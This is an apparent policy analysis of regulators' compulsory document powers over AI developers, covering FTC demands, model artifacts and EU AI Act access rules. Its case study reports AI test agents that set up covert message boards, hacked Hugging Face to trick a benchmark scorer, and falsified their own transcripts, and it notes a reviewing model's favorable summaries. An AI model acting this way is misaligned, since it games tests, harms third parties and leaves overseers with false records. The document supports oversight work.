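# What AI overseers should be able to compel from developers: lessons from regulators' document demands

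## Compulsory demands and the records AI developers keep

A compulsory demand is a legal order by which a public authority makes a company hand over records, answer questions or give access, with a penalty for refusal. Antitrust and consumer regulators have relied on such orders for decades, and environmental, aviation and online-safety regulators have their own versions. By the end of 2026, AI developers were receiving them from both EU and US authorities. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the EU AI Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) served demands of more than 50 pages each on OpenAI and Anthropic.

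AI developers keep many records and objects for each model, which researchers call artifacts: training data, code, test results, logs, internal messages, and the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that let anyone with suitable hardware run the model. Which of these should oversight bodies, the public authorities that supervise AI developers, be able to force a developer to produce? Most of the evidence comes from other regulators, who have long experience of getting documents from reluctant companies. That evidence transfers imperfectly because airlines and cigarette makers had nothing quite like model weights, but the procedure for demanding documents transfers much better.

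### From legal basis to court order

The civil investigative demand, which a US agency can issue before it files any lawsuit, is a good example because Congress put nearly every step into one section of the FTC Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full. The section sets a low threshold. The commission needs reason to believe that someone *may* hold material relevant to an unfair or deceptive practice or to an antitrust violation. It need not suspect the recipient of anything, so a developer's suppliers, customers and cloud hosts can receive demands too. The one firm check at this stage is that a commissioner must sign each demand, under a resolution of the commission, and cannot delegate the signature to staff.

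The agency must state in the demand what conduct it is investigating and which law applies. It must also describe each class of documents precisely enough for the recipient to identify the material, set a return date that leaves reasonable time to collect it, and name the official who will take custody of it. The agency then serves the demand by hand or registered mail, or abroad under the rules US courts use for foreign service.

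Soon after being served, the recipient must meet the agency's staff to negotiate the scope of the demand. The FTC requires the company to bring someone who knows its record-keeping or information systems, and the two sides discuss formats, ways to cut the cost, and how to claim privilege, the right to withhold confidential communications with lawyers. Staff may then agree in writing to narrow requests or extend the deadline, according to the FTC's advice on non-compliance. The commission's proposals for overhauling its procedure, set out in the Federal Register's *rules of practice* (2012), tied any extension to continued progress and barred recipients from petitioning against the demand unless they had first taken a meaningful part in the meeting. With an AI developer, this meeting may well be the agency's first chance to learn which logs exist and when they will be deleted.

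A recipient that still objects can petition the commission to modify the demand or set it aside, within 20 days of service or by the return date, whichever comes first. A petition pauses the compliance deadline only for the disputed parts. The full commission rules on the petition (FTC, 2025), so the agency judges its own demand. Skipping the petition is still risky. Tracers Information Specialists, under investigation over its dealings in personal data, refused parts of a demand as confidential, irrelevant and burdensome. It never petitioned and, by the FTC's account, raised no timely objection at the scope meeting either. A federal court in Florida enforced the demand in June 2016, according to National Law Review's *FTC CIDs, Motions to Quash and Properly Preserving Objections*.

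The material the recipient hands over is called the production. It comes with a sworn certificate, in which someone who knows the facts attests that the production contains everything the agency demanded that the company has in its "possession, custody, or control". A careless certificate can later be used as evidence against the company. In later litigation, a court sanctioned Amazon for conduct it found "tantamount to bad faith", partly because the company had wrongly withheld documents the FTC had demanded. The FTC notes that the evidence included an inaccurate certificate signed by a company lawyer.

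If the company refuses, the agency cannot fine it under this section. It has to ask a federal district court for an order, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. The FTC lists twelve such actions filed between February 2016 and July 2018. In all eleven that had ended when it published the list, either the court enforced the demand or the recipient complied and settled. The FTC compiled this list itself and chose which cases to bring. Most of the recipients were little-known firms, though the insurer Humana was the obvious exception. The list also doesn't show how long compliance took, which might matter more to a developer with good lawyers than the eventual result.

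Some demands give companies a reason to comply promptly even without a contempt ruling. Section 6(b) of the same act lets the FTC order a company to file special reports, and a company that fails to file them owes a penalty for every day after a thirty-day grace period. EU law has a similar fine, called a periodic penalty, that grows each day until the recipient complies. In merger reviews, the FTC says the parties have no obligation to answer its second request for information, but they cannot lawfully complete the deal until they do.

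### Five instruments

A demand for documents is one of five instruments that regulators use, and each gets at something different.

- A standing reporting duty makes a company file set information on a schedule, or after an event, without anyone asking. US drug makers must file certain agreements within 10 business days of signing them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside its own company.
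- A written question makes the company compose an answer. It can bring out facts that no existing document contains, though the company's lawyers will probably draft the reply.
- A document demand gets at what employees wrote at the time, often before they knew that an investigator would read it.
- Testimony puts a named person under oath, and the investigator can follow up on an evasive answer.
- An inspection sends officials to look at premises or systems for themselves, which leaves the company the least room to choose what they see.

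Legislatures tend to grant these powers in bundles. Counsel Stack's *Investigations, Inspections and Inquiries Under the Consumer Product Safety Act* has chapters on inspections, subpoenas, hearings, depositions and special orders. A single FTC civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and testimony, but it doesn't give the agency the right to enter the recipient's premises.

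Overseers need the power to demand documents as well as reports, because a reporting duty is the cheapest instrument but also the hardest to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should report about models they use internally. It acknowledges that outsiders may be unable to confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them, so a developer could understate its risks. It nonetheless argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later turn out to be false. This seems right only where somebody can later compel the developer to produce the underlying records, since regulators would otherwise have to rely on the developer's word.

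### What one model leaves behind

Commercial developers rarely publish their files, so the clearest view of the files that developing a model produces comes from a project that released nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, which published the data, code, intermediate checkpoints, evaluation code and training logs. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its main reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. Frontier models are far bigger, but developing them produces much the same kinds of files.

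"Training data" can refer to several datasets. The Olmo team had a pool of 9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of cleaned text, from which it drew a mix of about 6 trillion for the main stage of training. An agency that demands "the training data" could receive either. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the main-stage data for the smaller Olmo model at 23.7 terabytes, counting four bytes a token. The post-training data, which teaches a model how to respond to users, comes to 180 gigabytes, less than a hundredth as much. For many questions about a model's conduct, the post-training data is the better set to request.

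Provenance records go with the data. They show where each item came from, under what license, what the filters removed, and in what order the model saw the rest. *SwaFlow* (2026), another open suite of language models, was published with its data order and code that regenerates the data behind any training step. An investigator with the same material could work out whether a particular text had reached a model by a particular date. The developer holds most of this material, and outside suppliers may hold the rest. The data remains available after training for as long as the developer stores it.

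Code takes up almost no space by comparison, and engineers routinely keep its history. The code includes a configuration file for each training run. The *SwaFlow* release has the configuration of every run in the paper, including some whose weights the team withheld. At a commercial company, a full set of these files may be the closest thing to an index of what the developer tried.

Developers save checkpoints, the states of a model partway through training, mainly because machines break. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day stretch of training at Meta with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. In the common setup it describes, the working weights take 2 bytes per parameter, but a snapshot from which training can resume takes 14, because it also stores a more precise copy of the weights and the optimizer's running statistics. For the larger Olmo model, that is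 64 gigabytes for the working weights and 448 for the snapshot. Training on *SwaFlow* saved a state every 20 billion tokens. At that interval, Olmo's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining would have produced 275 snapshots totaling about 123 terabytes, several times the size of the pretraining data.

Few saved states are meant to last. In the design that Han and colleagues tested, on models of up to 40 billion parameters, the system keeps small incremental saves in the training machines' memory and purges them once a full snapshot has been saved to remote storage. The developer decides how long to keep the full snapshots, unless a law requires otherwise. The remote storage may belong to a cloud company such as Amazon, which is one reason the word "control" in the FTC's statute is useful. It means a developer can't put its checkpoints out of reach by storing them on another company's disks.

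The final weights of even a very large model can fit on one ordinary hard drive. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download as 1.56 terabytes. At 2 bytes per parameter it would be 5.6 terabytes, so Moonshot evidently uses a more compact number format. A snapshot from which training could resume would be about 39 terabytes, at 14 bytes per parameter. Because final weights are so portable, it matters a great deal whether an oversight body takes a copy or examines them on the developer's own systems.

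Developers produce more evaluation results than they publish. The Olmo team chose its recipe by testing small trial models. It then ran the middle stage of training twice in parallel, merged the two runs and picked a checkpoint, and it ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. A commercial developer that works this way will hold results for many models it never released, and a demand limited to the released model will miss any dangerous behavior in the others. The scores are based on transcripts, which are logs of single model runs that include the model's actions and, where the developer kept it, its written reasoning. Transcripts are mostly text. At four bytes a token, a run that filled Kimi K3's million-token context window would take 4 megabytes, and a hundred thousand such runs would take 400 gigabytes, so lack of space is a poor excuse for deleting them. Outside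 testers may also have copies of the results from their own tests.

Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough, and that process produces risk assessments, sign-offs, minutes and many messages. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside a 24-hour window for stress tests before it opened its model Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use. In a dispute over that decision, the most revealing evidence would be the findings that reached the people in charge during those hours and what they wrote to one another about them. Such messages are stored on the company's own accounts or a software vendor's. Their volume depends on how many people's accounts the agency wants searched, and how long they are kept depends on deletion settings that the company controls.

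Security records cover who had access to the model weights, how the company monitors its models, what testers found and what happened in each incident. The developer's security team normally holds them. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation organization METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An oversight body would want a list of such vulnerabilities, but the list would also help someone trying to steal the weights. Incident write-ups are short and likely to be kept, while raw access logs are bulky and more likely to be deleted automatically after a set period.

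Deployment logs, the transcripts of a model in real use, are the last kind of record. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that rules built around discrete models or systems will probably fail to address the risks of agents, AI systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human oversight. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation, a difference nobody could have found by examining the model's weights.

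Developers keep logs of how people use their models through their own services, unless they have promised customers not to. Business customers may hold other logs, and when people download an open model like Kimi K3 and run it themselves, its maker may have none. The volume of logs grows with use, and privacy is a good reason to delete them early. Logs of internal deployment raise fewer privacy problems, and overseers can use them to settle questions that a company would otherwise answer in a sentence, such as how long its models work without a human steering them, or what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

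### How to judge a power

A power to compel records should be judged first by whether it covers the decisive record, the artifact that would settle the question at issue. The FTC's statute covers tangible things and "documentary material", which it defines with a list that starts with books and ends with charts. A developer could argue that a model checkpoint is neither a tangible thing nor documentary material. A power that clearly covers weights is still of little use to an agency that needs to know what the executives had read.

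How quickly an overseer must obtain a record also depends on whether anyone can recreate it. An investigator who has the weights and the test code can rerun an evaluation years later, but can't recreate an argument between two managers or a customer's session from last spring. The 20 days for a petition, plus however long a court takes, may exceed how long such records are kept. Demands for these records therefore need to be backed by a retention duty, which is a legal duty to create or keep records before anyone asks for them.

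How complete a production is depends partly on how the agency words its demand. The sworn certificate gives the agency a person to hold responsible, but it covers only records that the agency described and the company still has. If the agency asks only about the released model, a developer can truthfully certify a production that omits all records of discarded runs.

Demands create work for both sides. The company has to find and review the material, and the agency has to read it or, in the case of 275 snapshots, find the hardware to run them. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work of regular reporting to come at the start, when a developer builds its inventory of internal models, but they did not measure it.

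The remaining test is how much harm the material handed over could do if it leaked or officials misused it. Leaked messages embarrass people and may expose trade secrets. A leaked description of safeguards helps anyone trying to get around them, and nobody can take back leaked model weights. An agency that demands every checkpoint for the sake of completeness takes on the greatest cost and risk, and it may still not have the message explaining why the company went ahead.

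## What outsiders learn when disclosure is voluntary

Overseers with no power to compel records still see some of them, because developers publish reports and invite outside researchers in. A compulsory demand is worthwhile only if it reveals something that voluntary disclosure doesn't. The best-documented case of voluntary disclosure followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and the AI agents under test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate.

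OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal software store, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents' tasks came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says in its technical report that it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

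### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July with METR, an evaluation organization, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood. They were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

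They could answer seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behavior. The first six resemble questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the last one, which is perhaps the most likely to shift some of the blame to a benchmark that OpenAI didn't make.

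OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded a good deal:

- the agents' use of unauthorized message boards during training, which had gone on since May
- the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the same message board to hack anyone else
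- whether the behavior belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty quotations of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to the company had more than a hundred, so they had to paraphrase some of the rest. OpenAI removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. It also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. In exchange, they got the right to open the report with a statement on whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that weren't noted in the text, and they state that it had not.

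These terms were better than earlier ones. When METR's staff first tested GPT-4 and Claude, they worked under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. METR (2025) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review of the company's safety tests on an open model. Outsiders have evidently bargained for better terms over time, but each improvement has needed the developer's consent.

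### What three visits produced

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full contents of the board, although the board arrived late on the final day of the first visit. On 3 August they proposed a much broader collection, which would have let them check that they had seen everything relevant, but offered to carry on without it as long as they could describe the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader collection would take substantial extra time to assemble.

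On the second visit, they measured how much of the activity was missing from their transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, picked out the 15 about the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, then repeated the exercise on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had assembled the transcripts by looking for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which is a reasonable way for a security team to start but gives a poor sample of what the agents were doing.

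To its credit, OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. With about 1,300 transcripts in all, they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the set. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they ended up with slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the week of the attack, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

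The larger set changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, in about 7% of those evaluated. All the cases they found were small tests, and they saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted the transcripts. But if OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report would have lacked this finding, and nobody outside the company could have known it was missing.

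The finding also bears on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share one definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth requires that a model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The investigators supplied much of the answer a month later, though it is still arguable because the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. These laws therefore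 make the duty to report depend on facts that may come out only if the developer agrees to an investigation.

The investigators had only six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they missed for some time, and its summaries often favored the agent it was reviewing. They saw no specific case of it lying but could not rule that out. They also ran twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behavior, but lacked the time to take in much of the analysis from three of them, including one on agents evading security monitoring. An oversight body that compelled the same transcripts would have just as much to read, though it could take longer than six days.

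### What stayed out of reach

The day before the agreement, METR published its view of what such an investigation requires, which is a convenient standard for comparison. The left-hand column below is based on The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behavior | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents; no access to the main model |
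| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Nothing on how training produced the behavior, which was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

The main model, which powered about 95% of the agents, was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That may well have been sensible containment, but OpenAI presumably still has the model, and an oversight body with the right powers could have asked for a supervised run. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can test whether the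 model would do the same again, or do something worse in a different setting.

The other large gap concerns what people at OpenAI knew. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took that deployment offline, fixed some weaknesses and restarted the tests on 7 July, a day before the activity that led to the attack.

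OpenAI volunteered these embarrassing facts. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and adds that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. The investigators could not check that explanation because their review covered neither the events of May nor OpenAI's safeguards. Only the messages between the on-call staff and their managers would show whether it was true, and the agreement gave outsiders no access to those. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents and included no code, while Hugging Face had published specific code and evidence from its own systems.

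Less than two weeks after both reports came out, Reuters revealed an incident that neither had covered. OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that company lawyers had pressured employees. It said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for when to report such things. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that independent researchers soon found signs of similar activity on at least 12 more websites.

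Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues mention this in a footnote but did not pursue it, because the question of a wider pattern was out of scope. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack and the wiki because both left traces on other people's servers. When an incident stays inside the developer's own systems, outsiders have no such traces to find. A senator's letter to OpenAI (Blumenthal, 2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while".

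Representative Pat Ryan says that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that the company refused to answer. But the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki. If Ryan is right, OpenAI reported to the authority it had a legal duty to inform and refused legislators who could only ask. The Commission has not said when the report arrived, which weakens the comparison, since OpenAI may have sent it only after journalists started asking. Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and Redwood any information, but OpenAI faces no penalty for ignoring his letter, as it would for ignoring a demand from the AI Office or the FTC.

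Critics of the investigation focused on its independence. Nolan quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor in Montreal, who said that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for future access and have to weigh how hard they can push. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, compared the exercise to an air-crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and the investigators get a few days to read the logs. The wreckage comparison seems too harsh, since many of the transcripts survived, but the point about time is fair.

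The investigators confirm much of what Krueger said. In a footnote, they say that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and there is no reason to doubt them, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter if the investigators hadn't depended on developers for future access.

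### A duty that nobody had yet enforced

A legal duty to publish may not remove the need for document demands. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later the AI Accountability Lab, a research group, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them, and it thinks another 20 models should have had one. Most summaries earned a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness.

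The lab assigned the grades and compiled the list of missing summaries itself, and the researchers call the list preliminary. The list depends partly on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if Sol is merely a variant of Luna. The blanks in the forms are harder to justify. The official template asks which web domains the provider crawled, and no provider named specific sites. Most said that they had used Common Crawl, a periodically updated archive of web pages, but didn't say which version, so nobody can work out which pages were included. Some answers were so hedged that they gave almost no information. For example, Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a certain step to filter illegal content. Even finding the documents took the researchers a lot of manual searching.

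The duty did have some effect. AIAL notes that many more providers had submitted summaries by the time enforcement began, probably because the date was approaching. But companies still did not fill in the awkward fields. One likely reason is that copyright holders can read the summaries too. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the researchers found nothing in Anthropic's summary about the domains it had scraped. A company in that position might give a regulator information in confidence that it would never publish.

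### Would compulsion make companies less candid?

The best argument for voluntary access is that people are more open when nobody forces them. OpenAI's researchers talked to the investigators at short notice during a busy period, and Wijk and colleagues found them forthcoming. The company handed over unredacted transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and raised the investigators' rate limit on its models from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A company answering a compulsory demand would more likely have sent its lawyers, and its staff might have said as little as they could.

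How much this matters depends on the type of record. The agents did not write their transcripts with a regulator in mind, and a legal power to obtain them will not change how a model reasons. It could lead the developer to keep fewer transcripts, but a retention duty can address that. But if employees expect an investigator to read their messages, some will talk by phone instead, and an engineer with doubts about a test may decide not to write them down. The case for voluntary access is therefore stronger for interviews and internal messages than for logs, although internal messages are also what the OpenAI investigation most obviously lacked.

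Voluntary access may discourage candor too, though the investigators' footnote records a worry rather than an observed effect. It can also penalize the more open companies. Arnold and Llerena argue that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, firms that offer information will face more scrutiny than firms that don't. A duty that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. They accept that a badly designed duty could backfire. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, and no law sets a minimum for those assessments, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less carefully. They recommend minimum requirements, clear confidentiality rules, and letting companies anonymize and aggregate some reports so that they aren't punished for thorough assessments. None of this measures how much a compulsory power would reduce candor.

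The critical August report did not end METR's relationship with the companies, although its authors had tempered it with that relationship in mind. Two months later, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR also continued to review Anthropic's risk reports. A subpoena might have done more damage to trust, but a company that had to admit some outside reviewer would have less reason to be selective about which one.

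Speed is a clearer advantage. The investigators published four weeks after reaching their agreement, whereas an FTC demand gives the recipient up to 20 days just to petition against it. But they were quick partly because their questions were narrow, and they nearly ended up with less than a third of the relevant activity because OpenAI saved time by not assembling the broader dataset. For serious incidents, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the emergency.

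The two approaches can also be combined. An oversight body could let invited researchers look first, then compel the developer to hand over what it withheld from them, provided the records still exist. Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena calling for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Before METR's review, a group of state attorneys general instructed OpenAI to preserve its records, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

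## The powers AI overseers hold at the end of 2026

OpenAI's outside investigators most lacked access to the main model and to the staff's internal messages. At the end of 2026, no single public authority could clearly have compelled access to both. The EU has the strongest powers over models, and the FTC has the strongest over documents and witnesses. Most other governments rely on reports that developers write themselves, or on developers' voluntary cooperation.

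### Documents and answers in the EU

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to compel answers from providers, the companies that develop such models and put them on the EU market. *Article 91* covers both the documentation that the act already requires a provider to draw up and "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying.

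The required documentation is easy to demand because the provider can't deny that it should exist. Article 53 requires every provider to document how it trained and tested its model. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

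Most of the records the investigators lacked would fall under "additional information". The article doesn't mention transcripts, results from discarded models or internal messages, so the Commission has to connect each to one of the provider's obligations. That should be simple for the transcript of an escape, which bears directly on how well the provider assessed its risks, but it would be harder for a year of messages among executives.

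The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers can reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request, whereas the FTC's meeting about scope is compulsory and takes place after the FTC has served its demand. The Commission can also send a request when its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, gives good reasons for one.

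It is slightly unclear how binding a first request is. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first ones "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can ignore a simple request without penalty, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which a company risks a fine for not responding only after the Commission has sent a second request. But Article 91 doesn't distinguish between two kinds of request, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) treats any failure to respond as grounds for a fine. If Euractiv is right about the practice, a company with something to hide risks less by ignoring the first request than by giving a misleading answer.

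### Access to the model itself

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model directly. According to Christoph, it can do so if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient or if the Scientific Panel has issued a qualified alert, a formal warning about a systemic risk. If the Commission wants to evaluate a model to check compliance, it should therefore ask for documents first and record why they were insufficient.

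The article mentions access through APIs, the interfaces that programs use to send requests to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Under Article 2 of the regulation, access may include:

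- the weights and the source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it

The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. It can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't comply by offering a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also require the provider to disable logging of the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Otherwise the provider could read each test as it arrived and work out what the Commission suspected.

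A developer can lock its own staff out of a model, as OpenAI did after the July incident. An evaluator with a right only to employee-level access would then have had no access to the model. The regulation has no such limit, so the Commission could at least argue for a supervised run.

The phrase "further appropriate technical means" in Article 92 is probably broad enough to cover weights, but a developer might object that the article doesn't mention them and that the Commission cannot add them by regulation. No court has yet had to decide. The regulation also leaves open whether "access" means inspecting the weights on the developer's own systems or receiving a copy. The Commission would have to choose in each decision, and developers will fight harder against handing over a copy.

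The Commission can have independent experts carry out the evaluation. In judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with a provider over at least the previous 12 months. It can also directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel for this work, whose listed members include Hjalmar Wijk, one of the METR investigators. Wijk knows the incident better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, but the Commission would have to weigh the agreement that gave the investigators access.

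Before these powers took effect, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access. It had no hands-on access to frontier models, so it welcomed OpenAI's offer of one, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to other models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office is still small for the job. Agence Europe put its safety staff at 40 out of 140 before the powers took effect.

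### The first requests

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office used Article 91 for the first time when it sent one set of questions on security and another on copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models. She didn't name the developers, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

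The security questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or AI, and how they secure the buildings and machines involved. They also covered the access developers give outside evaluators, how developers handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel the Commission also wanted to know whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

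The copyright questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the companies with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

The questions, as far as the reports describe them, are mainly about the companies' practices, and the recipients' lawyers probably drafted many of the answers. Sending such questions is a reasonable way to begin with more than 30 companies. The Commission can also test the answers later, since an inadequate answer is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

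By October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the summer's breaches, and whether the breaches had hit any organizations based in the EU, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's model had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. The requests for more detail were probably new, but Virkkunen's public description in October covered the same topics as the August requests, so the press may have merged two rounds.

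In early December, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The implementing regulation lets the Commission use its investigative powers, including the power to demand access to a model, before it opens proceedings.

### Does the AI Act cover an escape during testing?

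OpenAI and Anthropic could dispute whether the Commission may investigate these incidents, since both occurred during testing. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is on the market or in service. The Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the law, describes this work as "not subject to this regulation". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing.

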